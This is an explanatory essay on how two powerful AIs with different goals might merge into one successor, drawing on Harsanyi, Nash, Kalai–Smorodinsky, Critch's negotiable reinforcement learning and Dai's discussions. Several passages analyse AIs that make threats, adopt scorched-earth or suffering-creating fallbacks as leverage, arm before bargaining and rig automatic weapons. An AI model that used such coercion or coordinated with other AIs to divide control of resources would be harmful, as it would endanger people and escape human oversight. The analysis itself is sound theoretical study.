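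Any point on a flat stretch of the frontier is a weighted average of the stretch's two endpoints, so a lottery between them can reach it in expectation. To get an expected 320 paperclips and 240 thumbtacks in the two-region example, the AIs could take an 80% chance of a successor that makes 300 of each and a 20% chance of one that makes 400 paperclips and no thumbtacks. The successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whichever weights the lottery selects.

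The repair works only if the loser cannot back out. Each AI has a reason to take part before the draw, but the loser would do better to fight afterwards if it still controlled its weapons. So the AIs would have to hand over their resources before they knew the result, perhaps to the machine that makes the draw.

A comment under the Harsanyi post credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with a solution of this kind, in which the successor's utility function depends on a coin flip. The successor would maximise U₁ after heads and U₂ after tails. It would satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory but violate Harsanyi's assumption about shared indifference, because it would care whether heads or tails leads to paperclips, while the original AIs do not. This leaves the original AIs no worse off as long as the coin flip is unrelated to how easily the successor can make either product.

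Another commenter accepted that such lotteries work but found them unsatisfying. The two AIs have to choose the odds by some other method, and the successor does not embody their joint preferences, because together they prefer a lottery to any of its possible results. Someone else asked what it meant for two agents to have joint preferences. The complaint matters little for a merger, since the AIs only need a successor that both can accept.

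### Breaking ties and curving the formula

The AIs could instead have their successor first maximise the weighted sum and then use another rule to choose between options that tie. In the simplest case, weights of 0.5 make every division tie, and an instruction to get as close as possible to 60% paperclips would break the tie. This produces the mixed universe of Alexander's story without a lottery.

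This solution is fragile, however. If matter turned out to yield 1% more paperclips than thumbtacks, the tie would disappear and the successor would make only paperclips. The 60% instruction would never apply unless the AIs had known this in advance and adjusted the weights. In Dai's example, the difference between a 95% and a 94% chance of success breaks the tie in the same way.

A successor with a tie-breaking rule still maximises the expected value of the weighted sum, but no single utility function can represent all its preferences. It would accept any loss on the tie-breaking rule for the tiniest chance of improving the weighted sum. This violates continuity, another of the four axioms, which requires that a small enough chance of something better not outweigh a definite loss.

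A more robust way to get a 60–40 division is to replace the straight weighted sum with a curved one:

0.6 × log U₁ + 0.4 × log U₂

The logarithm rises steeply near zero and more slowly after that, so the successor avoids leaving either AI with very little. In the simplest case, this formula gives exactly 60% paperclips. It still does if matter yields 1% more paperclips than thumbtacks, because multiplying a utility by 1.01 only adds a constant to its logarithm. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem has a closely related form, but it uses each side's gain over the fallback outcome.

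The effect of the curve depends on whether the successor applies it before or after averaging over possible futures. If it takes the logarithms of the utilities in each future and then averages across futures, it maximises expected utility. But it no longer maximises a weighted sum of U₁ and U₂, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must violate the Pareto principle in some cases.

To see how, imagine 100 units of matter whose properties nobody knows yet. There is a 50% chance that each unit can make either 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and a 50% chance that it can make either 1 paperclip or 3 thumbtacks. The curved formula always assigns 60 units to paperclips and 40 to thumbtacks, so the AIs can expect 120 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks. A successor that used the straight sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would make whichever product suited the matter, so they could expect 150 of each, which is better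 for both. In Dai's example, the curved formula can't rank the possible futures, because each one leaves at least one AI with a utility of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

The successor avoids both problems if it calculates each original AI's expected utility for a whole plan before taking logarithms. In the example with unknown matter, it chooses the plan that gives an expected 150 of each. In Dai's example, it pursues paperclips with 60% probability and staples with 40%, or flips a fair coin if the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato describe a general family of such formulas, which apply a curve to each individual's expected utility and then add the results.

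This successor does not maximise expected utility, because it can prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. It also has to keep to its original plan, which was to use all 100 units for paperclips if the matter turned out to be better for them. If it applied the formula again after learning this, it would use only 60. Reapplying the formula each time would return the AIs to an expected 120 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks. In Dai's example, it would want to flip the coin again after a flip.

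*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, argues that agents can give up independence without becoming irrational or exploitable. For a merged AI, this seems right only if it chooses one plan at the start and sticks to it. That plan will be Pareto-optimal, so by the fungibility theorem it also maximises some weighted sum. The curved formula then matters mainly on flat stretches of the frontier, where several plans tie for the highest weighted sum and the formula picks one.

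Dai concluded in 2008 that AIs should not be expected to conform to standard decision theory, because it was made for individuals and AIs may have to represent the beliefs and interests of groups. He argued that the definition of rationality therefore needs to be broader. The lottery over weights narrows this conclusion, since two AIs that agree about the probabilities can use it to reach any point on the frontier and still end up with a successor that is rational by the usual standard. But the successor's utility function may not reflect the bargain they made. For example, if the coin flip favours staples, the successor maximises only staples.

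## What if the two AIs hold different beliefs?

Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum of utilities only if the two AIs agree about probabilities. AIs built by different makers in different galaxies might disagree, and even a small disagreement can prevent a merger.

Dai gave an example in the same 2008 message as the paperclip and staple AIs. Two AIs find an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors (the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees evidence). Before they can try the lock, they have to decide whether to merge.

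If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, which is better than keeping the dollar. If they merge into an AI that averages their priors, the new AI gives each guess a 45% chance. An attempt is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils, so the merged AI tries neither guess. Both original AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

The example works only if each AI wants the contents for itself. If they had the same utility function, each would see the other's attempt as a waste of money and would welcome a merged AI that prevented it. The two could also wait a day and merge once the safe was open or their dollars were gone. But different priors could affect a great many decisions about distant galaxies, and if the AIs waited for evidence to settle every disagreement, they might never merge.

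### Why averaging beliefs fails

Economists had already found that the problem is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs and, separately, their members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal decisions. A group can meet these conditions only by taking its beliefs from one member and ignoring the rest, which is called a dictatorial rule. In the safe example, such a group would try one AI's guess and never the other's.

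Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar result for groups that maximise expected utility. Except in some special cases, weak versions of the Pareto principle lead to a form of dictatorship. A strong version leads to a contradiction unless the members have identical beliefs or identical utilities.

One response is to weaken the Pareto principle. As *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) explains, Mongin blamed "spurious unanimity", in which people prefer the same option only because their differences in beliefs and values cancel out. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates this with two gentlemen considering a duel, each 85% sure that he would win. Winning is worth 1 to either man, while losing is worth −5 to the first and 0 to the second, who does not mind dying. The duel is therefore worth 0.1 to the first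 and 0.85 to the second. Staying at home is worth 0 to both, so both want to fight. A planner who averages their beliefs and their utilities would value the duel at −0.75.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that averaging both beliefs and utilities becomes possible if the Pareto principle applies only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, found a set of axioms satisfied only by the rule that averages the beliefs, adjusts the utilities to have the same range, and adds them up. A planner who wants to prevent a pointless death has good reason to use such a rule. But the two AIs would refuse to merge under it, and nobody has the authority to make them, even though their shared preference for staying apart is spurious.

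Averaging beliefs can also give different results depending on whether the planner does it before or after learning something new. Suppose both gentlemen discover that the second does not have a superior weapon, a possibility they had taken into account. Averaging their beliefs after this news gives the first man a 72% chance of winning, while averaging them beforehand and then updating the average gives him an 83% chance. Dietrich proved that, under mild conditions, a group avoids this discrepancy only if it combines beliefs by a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them.

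This makes the safe example worse. Suppose the lock has a million possible combinations, and each AI is 90% sure of its own guess and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all the others. With equal weights, the geometric average gives each guess a probability of about 0.3%, so the AIs' successor would be more than 99% sure that both guesses were wrong.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, explored another way to avoid the impossibility: letting an agent's utilities depend on the state of the world. The first AI's 90% confidence in its guess can then be redescribed as 45% confidence combined with caring twice as much about what happens if the guess is right. Its expected utility from trying is still 0.45 × 6 = 2.7. Redescribing both AIs in this way gives them the same probabilities, and the impossibility disappears. But an agent's choices then no longer distinguish its beliefs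 from its values, and Mongin thought that a theory this permissive gives up much of what makes Bayesian decision theory distinctive. This drawback may be acceptable in a merger, where only the successor's choices matter.

### Critch's theorem

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, worked out what such a successor would do as it learns. His paper *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two parties, such as countries that would otherwise race to build rival AIs, who build a machine to act for both of them. The parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

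By the same geometric argument as in the fungibility theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first party expects by its own beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is the same for the second. Each expectation is a sum over everything the machine might observe, and each party multiplies the possibilities by its own probabilities. The machine can therefore work out separately what to do after each series of observations. After observations *o*, it should choose the action that maximises

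w₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁[U₁ given *o*] + w₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂[U₂ given *o*]

P₁(*o*) is the probability that the first party's prior assigned to those observations, given what the machine had done. The formula is recursive because it calculates expected utilities for a machine that will follow the same rule at every later step.

The machine thus judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. Each party's weight becomes its original weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what the machine observed, so the party that predicted better gets more priority. Suppose the weights start out equal and an event occurs that A thought 80% likely and B thought 20% likely. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to weights of 80% and 20%. After a second event of the same kind, the weights are about 94% and 6%. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change,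 and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 utils from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20 utils. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can match this. With roughly equal weights it always halves the cake, and with very unequal weights it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

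The rule also removes the reason to refuse a merger in the safe example. The merged AI judges the first guess by the first AI's beliefs and the second guess by the second AI's. It tries both and uses the contents for the goal of whichever AI was right. Each original AI expects 2.7, the same as if it stayed separate.

### The frozen lake experiment

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, NeurIPS 2018) presented a small working version. Its agent moved around a grid representing a frozen lake, with one goal square for each of the two principals it served. Principal 1 believed that every move would succeed, while Principal 2 believed that the ice was slippery and that each move had a 20% chance of leaving the agent on a neighbouring square it had not aimed for.

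When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for Principal 2's goal. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned and went to Principal 1's goal. Each success multiplied Principal 1's weight, relative to Principal 2's, by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes raised that weight about sixfold. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to Principal 2's goal.

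The researchers also ran 100 simulations from each point on the route, using the losing principal's beliefs, to estimate how that principal would rate its chances. On the firm ice, Principal 2 would have expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, and a much smaller one afterwards. On the slippery ice, Principal 1 would have known after one move that it would get nothing. The experiment confirms that an agent can follow the rule in a very simple world. The principals were only sets of beliefs and goals in the program, so the experiment could not show whether a real party would accept the loss.

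### A bet on the future of the universe

A merged AI of this kind is an ongoing bet between the two original AIs. Bargaining sets the starting weights, which then shift toward whichever AI made better predictions, changing the final mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI starts with 60% of the weight, and an event happens that it thought 20% likely and the thumbtack AI thought 80% likely, its weight falls to 27%.

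Suppose each AI's utility is again the square root of its share of the matter, and the weights start out equal. The paperclip AI thinks some event is 80% likely, and the thumbtack AI thinks it is 20% likely. Before using any of the matter, both AIs will find out whether the event happened.

| | Fixed weights | Shifting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paperclips if the event happens | 50% | 94% |
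| Share of paperclips if it does not | 50% | 6% |
| Utility that each AI expects | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Average utility of each AI if the true chance is 50% | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Both AIs prefer the shifting weights, although at the true odds in the last row, both would do better without the bet. If each extra unit of matter is always worth the same and the starting weights are equal, the first event that the two had predicted differently would commit the whole universe to one product.

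Critch did not recommend this. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he called the theorem partly a negative result, because a designer who cares only about getting the parties to agree may exploit their different beliefs by making them bet against each other. The economist Qu has proposed a stricter Pareto criterion to justify a benevolent authority in blocking some trades that depend on conflicting beliefs. Two AIs that meet in space have no such authority. They could agree not to bet, but each would expect to be worse off for it.

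The bet is large only if the AIs still disagree after they have talked. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with the same prior cannot disagree once their beliefs are common knowledge. Critch told Filan that both assumptions are far from true of people. Two AIs could remove some disagreements by exchanging data, and Critch suggests in his paper that one party might even accept a lower weight in return for the other's information. Their priors could still differ after that exchange. Hanson has argued that rational agents should not simply accept such differences, because each should ask how it came to have its prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes a counterexample from Dai, in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Such a robot may have no reason, judging by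 its own beliefs, to adopt anyone else's prior.

### Would the loser keep to the bet?

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, noted that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. In the square-root example, a thumbtack AI that loses the bet keeps 6% of the matter, which is worth 0.24 to it. If it still had its weapons and a 40% chance of winning a war that destroyed nothing, it would rather fight. Both AIs therefore have to hand over their resources before they know who has won, as with a lottery over the weights.

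Critch's proof gives a reason to think the merged AI would keep shifting its weights after that. The AI behaves as if someone had flipped a hidden coin at the start. Heads means the first party's beliefs are true and its utility function is the correct one to pursue, and tails means the same for the second party. The AI never sees the coin, but it updates its estimate of how the coin landed as evidence comes in. Under this description, it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose goal never changes, so it has no motive to stop shifting the weights. The builders would have to give it this whole structure, because an AI given only the current weights as its final goal would try to prevent any future shift.

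Dai made a related reply when a reader raised Critch's result. Dai expected AIs that merge to use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents who use one can combine into a third who uses it too. This is similar to how theorists look for procedures that an agent would not want to replace when it can rewrite itself. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory, Dai's own proposal, might already qualify. An agent that follows this theory chooses one policy at the outset for every world it might be in, gives each world a fixed importance, and does not revise its plans as it learns. If two such agents add up their weighted values world by world, they form another agent of the same kind, much as in Mongin's redescription of beliefs as values.

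This is a good answer to the worry that a merged AI would be irrational or unstable, but the merger is still a bet. The merged agent still favours paperclips in the worlds that the paperclip AI thought likely and thumbtacks in the others, and only one of those worlds is real. Dai's suggestion, like Critch's theorem, also leaves out logical uncertainty, which is doubt about the results of calculations an agent has not finished. Real machines can change their beliefs just by thinking for longer, and neither proposal determines how the weights should change when they do.

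## How would relative power set the terms?

If a merged goal is to count each side's values in proportion to its power, the two AIs have to agree on what power means. It could be an AI's chance of winning a war, the resources it holds, or the harm it can do. These measures can lead to very different terms, because an AI that is certain to lose a war may still be able to leave the winner with almost nothing.

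In bargaining theory, all three kinds of power matter through their effect on the fallback outcome. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats competing moral theories as bargainers, but its account of the fallback applies equally to AIs. A side that would gain little from a deal can more easily walk away, which strengthens its position.

### Utilities have no common scale

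Giving both AIs the same utility, or maximising their total utility, would ignore power, but neither rule has a definite meaning because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. The zero point is also arbitrary, as Nash explained in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Temperature scales are similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units.

Scoring each AI's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1 is not neutral, because the result depends on which outcomes are listed. If the thumbtack AI adds an unreachable, imaginary universe with twice as much matter, all of it thumbtacks, that universe scores 1, and turning the real universe entirely into thumbtacks scores only 0.5. A successor that gave both functions equal weight would then make only paperclips.

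This convention also rewards exaggeration. The thumbtack AI could pretend that it values any universe with at least 99% thumbtacks at 1 and every other universe at 0. With equal weights, a universe with 99% thumbtacks and 1% paperclips would then score 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, while an all-paperclip universe would score only 1. The thumbtack AI would get 99% of the matter by lying about its goal. Other conventions adjust the scales so that both utilities vary equally across the possible outcomes, but the AIs would then have to agree on how likely each outcome is.

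### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash found a rule that works with any choice of scales. Under this rule, the two AIs choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over the fallback outcome. If one AI multiplies its utilities by 10, every product becomes 10 times as large, so the same deal still has the largest product.

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. The deal then has to meet three conditions:

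- No other deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- If some options disappear, but the deal the two sides would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

Only the product rule meets all three conditions. The scales can be chosen so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No achievable deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two sides could hold a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the original one, and the product of their expected gains would be above 1. All the achievable deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two sides and has one edge along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would require a gain of 1 for each side. Cutting the square down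 to the achievable deals removes only options the two sides would not have chosen, so by the third condition the answer stays the same.

In the war example, fighting would destroy 20% of the matter and is worth 0.48 to A, the paperclip AI, and 0.32 to B, the thumbtack AI. If a deal gives A the share *x*, the product of the gains is

(*x* − 0.48) × (0.68 − *x*)

This is 0.0096 at *x* = 0.60 and reaches its maximum of 0.0100 at *x* = 0.58. A therefore gets 58%, not the 60% that its odds of victory suggest. The odds determine what each AI could expect from fighting, but the AIs save 20% by not fighting only if both agree, and they split that 20% equally.

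More generally, if war would destroy a fraction *d* of the matter, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 × *d*, so the split gets closer to 50–50 as war becomes more destructive. Alexander's 60–40 split is Nash's solution only if war destroys nothing, in which case neither AI has any reason to prefer a deal.

The same calculation shows how the other kinds of power affect the terms:

| What happens if talks fail | Fallback for A | Fallback for B | A's share | B's share |
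|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that A has a 60% chance of winning and that destroys 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 58% | 42% |
| War that A is sure to win and that destroys 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| War that A is sure to win and that destroys 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 55% | 45% |
| Standoff in which each holds half the matter and uses 1% of the total for defence | 0.49 | 0.49 | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, B gets 45% of the universe even though it has no chance of victory. In the last row, A gains nothing from its military advantage, because neither AI would attack if talks failed.

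A version of the rule used by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can reproduce Alexander's numbers. It raises each gain to a power before multiplying, so that one party can count for more than the other. With powers of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A gets 60% of the savings as well as 60% of what would survive a war, so the split is 60–40 however destructive the war would be. But these powers usually represent something like bargaining skill. The odds of victory have already affected the fallback, so using them to set the powers as well counts A's military strength twice.

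If every unit of matter is equally useful for both goals, a successor that maximises a weighted sum needs a lottery or a tie-breaking rule to carry out the 58–42 deal, just as it would for a 60–40 split. If each AI's utility is instead the square root of its share, Nash's solution gives A 59% of the matter, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.55 on A's utility in the sum.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

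Nash's third condition is the controversial one. Critics object that removing options can change the balance of bargaining power, even if nobody would have chosen those options (Nakamura, 2025). In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that another set of axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

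In the war example, the two rules agree. A could get at most 0.68 and B at most 0.52, which is a gain of 0.2 over war for each, so both rules give each AI half of that gain. The rules disagree if war would destroy everything and all matter can become paperclips but only half of it can become thumbtacks. Nash's rule then gives each AI half the universe, because the limit on thumbtacks only removes deals in which B gets more than half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A two-thirds and B one-third, because A's best possible outcome is twice as good as B's.

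Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's third condition with a different one. Roughly, if new options let one side get more at every level of utility for the other, that side must not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this, and no rule that meets the remaining axioms can satisfy both conditions. So theorists who disagree about the solution disagree about which of two plausible principles to give up. Two AIs could have the same dispute over a sixth of the universe, since each would favour the rule that gave it more.

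### Threats

So far, neither AI has been able to change the fallback outcome. But suppose B can adopt a scorched-earth strategy that would make war destroy 50% of the matter instead of 20%. The fallback falls to 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Peace now saves 0.50, which the AIs split equally, so A gets 55% and B gets 45%. B gains three percentage points, even though the strategy also worsens its own prospects in a war.

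Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases like this. Each side begins by committing itself to a threat, which it will carry out if talks fail. The two then make their demands. If they can meet both demands, they do so, and otherwise they carry out the threats. Each side chooses its threat knowing how it will affect the eventual deal. When the two AIs are dividing matter worth 1 in total, the result is

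A's share = ½ × (1 + A's fallback − B's fallback)

The split depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks, so B gains from any threat that would hurt A more than it would hurt B. The scorched-earth strategy lowers A's fallback by 0.18 and B's by 0.12, and B's share rises by half the difference, or 0.03. B would gain more if it could ruin half of A's paperclips after losing the war without putting any thumbtacks at risk. A's fallback would then fall from 0.48 to 0.24 while B's stayed at 0.32, and A would get only 46%, although it would still have a 60% chance of winning the war.

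The model assumes that both sides would carry out their threats. Once talks have failed, B has no reason to burn matter that it might still win, so A may not believe the threat. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gave the theory a firmer foundation and extended it to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Abreu and Pearce found enforcement much less of a problem in that setting than in Nash's original one. A merger happens only once, however, so B would need some other way to make the threat credible, such as a weapon that fires automatically.

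### Pricing in an arms race

Believers in mergers argue that two AIs could predict how an arms race would end and write the result into the merged utility function, so neither would have to build terrible weapons to get good terms. If B could easily make a weapon that would ruin half of what A values, the successor would care more about thumbtacks, which B values.

Suppose building the scorched-earth weapon would use up 2% of the contested matter. If B built it, Nash's rule would divide the remaining 98%, giving A 53.9% of the original total and B 44.1%. Both do better if they agree before B builds it and split the saved 2% equally, which gives A 54.9% and B 45.1%. The threat still leaves A with about three percentage points less than it would otherwise get. This works only if B could finish the weapon before A could stop it, and A could verify this. To prove it, B might have to reveal information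 that would help A win a war.

This reply covers only the weapons the AIs could build after they meet. Each may have been expanding for a very long time before that, and has to decide in advance how well armed to be. If B spends the 2% before the meeting, it gets 44.1% instead of the 42% it would get with no such weapon, so it gains by arming. A likewise gains from weapons that improve its chances or threaten thumbtacks, and from defences that would make a war less destructive. If the two sides' preparations cancel out, the shares stay roughly the same and the AIs have wasted the matter they used to prepare. Merging may therefore avoid the war and the last stage of the arms race, but not the earlier stages.

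In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, the economists Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) modelled a similar problem, in which rivals can invest in "guns" before they bargain. Guns improve the fallback of the rival who invests in them but use up resources that the two could have shared. When the rivals were in identical positions, both did best under the equal sacrifice solution, in which each side gives up the same amount compared with its best possible outcome. Of the rules compared, this one gave the fallback the least influence. The economists concluded that norms against threats can reduce the losses from conflict, even if they look like empty rhetoric.

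*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds the possibility of trade between the rivals. Under Nash's rule, they always arm to some extent. If the gains from trade are large enough, at least one other rule lets them keep the peace without arming, but if the gains are small, they arm under every rule studied. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs may have little to gain from trade, so they could end up arming under any of these rules. Changing the formula would not necessarily help them. In the simple war example, equal sacrifice also gives A 58%, if each side's best possible outcome is one that leaves the other just willing to sign.

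### Telling trade from extortion

An AI could try to remove the incentive by refusing to reward threats that the other side makes only to be bought off, but these are hard to identify. B's ability to fight an ordinary war also affects the terms, and B would use that ability even if it had no hope of influencing A. By contrast, B would have no use for the scorched-earth strategy if A ignored it.

The LessWrong writer Diffractor turned this distinction into a proposal. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) discusses the CoCo value, a rule for players who can pay each other money. Under this rule, as in Nash's model of threats, players do better if they invent nastier ways to hurt their opponents. For example, if a player gains an option that they don't care about but their opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the player can demand $500 for not using it.

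The rule assumes that having more options never makes a player worse off, an assumption Diffractor thought should be rejected. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel makes that driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that the two drivers take turns swerving.

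Diffractor's alternative is a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing, and neither acts just to cause harm. In the war example, B's fallback would be an ordinary war, worth 0.32 to it, instead of scorched earth, worth 0.20. B would gain nothing from the scorched-earth strategy, and the split would return to 58–42. The proposal removes the incentive for extortion but leaves much of the incentive to arm, because a weapon that improved B's chance of winning would still improve its terms.

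Diffractor considered the proposal unfinished. There may be many such fallbacks, with no principled way to choose one. For example, if each AI would attack only if it expected the other to attack, both war and the standoff in the table above would qualify. A would get 58% with war as the fallback and 50% with the standoff. It is also unclear how to extend the idea to more than two players, because the value of an alliance depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights. A commenter added that an agent might do best by committing never to back down, in which case its threat is part of a sensible policy and not a bluff. Basing the fallback on what happens when talks fail would be more realistic, but if the AIs always reach agreement, they never find out what would have happened.

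Even without threats, two AIs may disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considered two players who will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always cheat. One player offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first player 14 points and the second 9. If the second player refuses, the first will cheat in every round. The second player would rather have 9 than 8, but an agent known to accept such offers would never get anything better.

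Yudkowsky's solution was to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. If a fair deal would give the opponent 12 points, the exploited player should refuse 9 points for itself and 14 for the opponent, but could accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. This wastes points, but the opponent gains nothing from a self-serving idea of fairness. The principle also rules out giving in to blackmail.

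An AI could apply the same principle with probabilities. Suppose B thinks 58–42 is fair but A insists on 65–35. If B accepts with a probability just under 59% and otherwise fights, A's expected payoff is slightly less than the 0.58 it would get from the fair deal. B's is about 0.34, close to the 0.35 it would get by always giving in. The drawback is a 41% chance of war whenever A sincerely disagrees with B about fairness.

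The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a variant in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. If A thinks 60–40 is fair and B thinks 50–50 is, then A gets 50%, B gets 40%, and the remaining 10% goes unused. Both do better than in a war, and neither can increase its own share by exaggerating. But A loses nothing by naming a lower figure for B, and commenters pointed out that A could threaten to do so unless B raised its figure for A. Yudkowsky's version discourages this because each step away from fairness leaves both sides worse off.

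All of these rules need a starting point that both sides can recognise as fair. Yudkowsky assumed one and described it as "magical". If the AIs use Nash's solution as the starting point, they still have to agree on a fallback, and B may claim that its scorched-earth weapon is an ordinary deterrent. Refusing to give in also works best if the other side foresees the refusal and never builds the weapon. Once the weapon exists and is set to fire automatically, an AI that refuses on principle may lose much more than the few percentage points it was protecting.

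### The cost of fearing war

An AI's attitude to risk also affects its terms. Suppose A values every unit of matter equally, but B's utility is the square root of its share. B is then averse to risk, because it would rather have half the matter for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. A war with a 40% chance of winning 80% of the matter gives B an expected utility of about 0.36, the same as a guaranteed share of 13%. Nash's rule now gives B about 31% of the matter instead of 42%. If only A has the square-root utility, A gets 47% instead of 58%, even though it is still more likely to win a war.

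Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reached a similar conclusion from a model in which both players choose how tough to be, and toughness always increases the risk that talks will break down. Identical players get half each, but a more risk-averse player gets less, because that player has more reason to avoid a breakdown and so chooses to be less tough.

Caring about what a war would destroy also reduces an AI's share. If A loses an extra 0.10 from fighting because it values the planets that would become battlefields, its fallback drops from 0.48 to 0.38 and its share from 58% to 53%. An AI that cared about living beings would therefore tend to get worse terms than an equally strong AI that cared only about paperclips.

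The disadvantage can be much larger for an AI that considers some outcomes worse than an empty universe. Suppose B could respond to a failure of talks by creating enormous suffering, and that this fallback is worth −1 to A and 0 to B. Under Nash's rule, A gets nothing. One possible remedy is to use the fallback only to limit what each side can demand, then choose the deal halfway between their highest demands. A would accept even an empty universe to avoid the suffering, and B would accept getting nothing because its fallback is worth 0 to it, so each could demand everything and they would get half each. Making the suffering worse would not increase B's share. But in the ordinary war example, this rule gives the same 58–42 split as Nash's, and scorched earth would still gain B its extra three percentage points.

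Each AI thus has a reason to appear less afraid of war than it is. The paperclip AI would want the thumbtack AI to see it as indifferent to risk and unattached to anything a war could destroy. Nash assumed that bargainers know each other's preferences, but two AIs from different galaxies would have to inspect each other to learn them.

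## How could each AI check that the deal is real?

After two AIs agree on terms, each still needs a reason to believe that the other will keep them. Dai illustrated the problem with two countries, A and B. Both know that A would have a 0.9 probability of conquering B in a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway when it loses the roll, which raises B's overall chance of being taken over to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

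B would do better to refuse the die roll, or to accept it and fight if it lost. If both sides would fight after losing, the roll changes nothing. Dai also considered a deal in which B submits without a roll and A compensates B for giving up its one-in-ten chance. But once A controls B, it can take the compensation back.

A merger is even more vulnerable to this problem, because an AI that has handed over everything can no longer retaliate. Before it hands over control, it has to know that the successor has the agreed goal and that the other AI is giving up as much as it promised.

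### Building the successor together

Secure joint construction, which Freeman suggested and Dai named, deals mainly with the successor's goal. The two AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a design, including how the successor will make decisions. They then build the successor while monitoring each other, transfer their resources to it and shut down.

An existing AI would be harder to check than this new machine. The AI can show the other side a copy of its program, but the other side cannot tell whether the AI is running that program. Even if it is, the other side may not be able to work out how the AI will behave, because Rice's theorem shows that no single method can determine for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. Two AIs that design a machine together can choose a program that both can analyse, and they can watch it being installed.

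A reader asked Dai for a version precise enough to program, and Dai replied with a game. Each player sends a program to a trusted construction service. The service builds one machine for each different program it receives, so two identical submissions produce a single machine. Each player can then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes all of that player's moves from then on. Finally, the machines and any players who kept their resources play a prisoner's dilemma.

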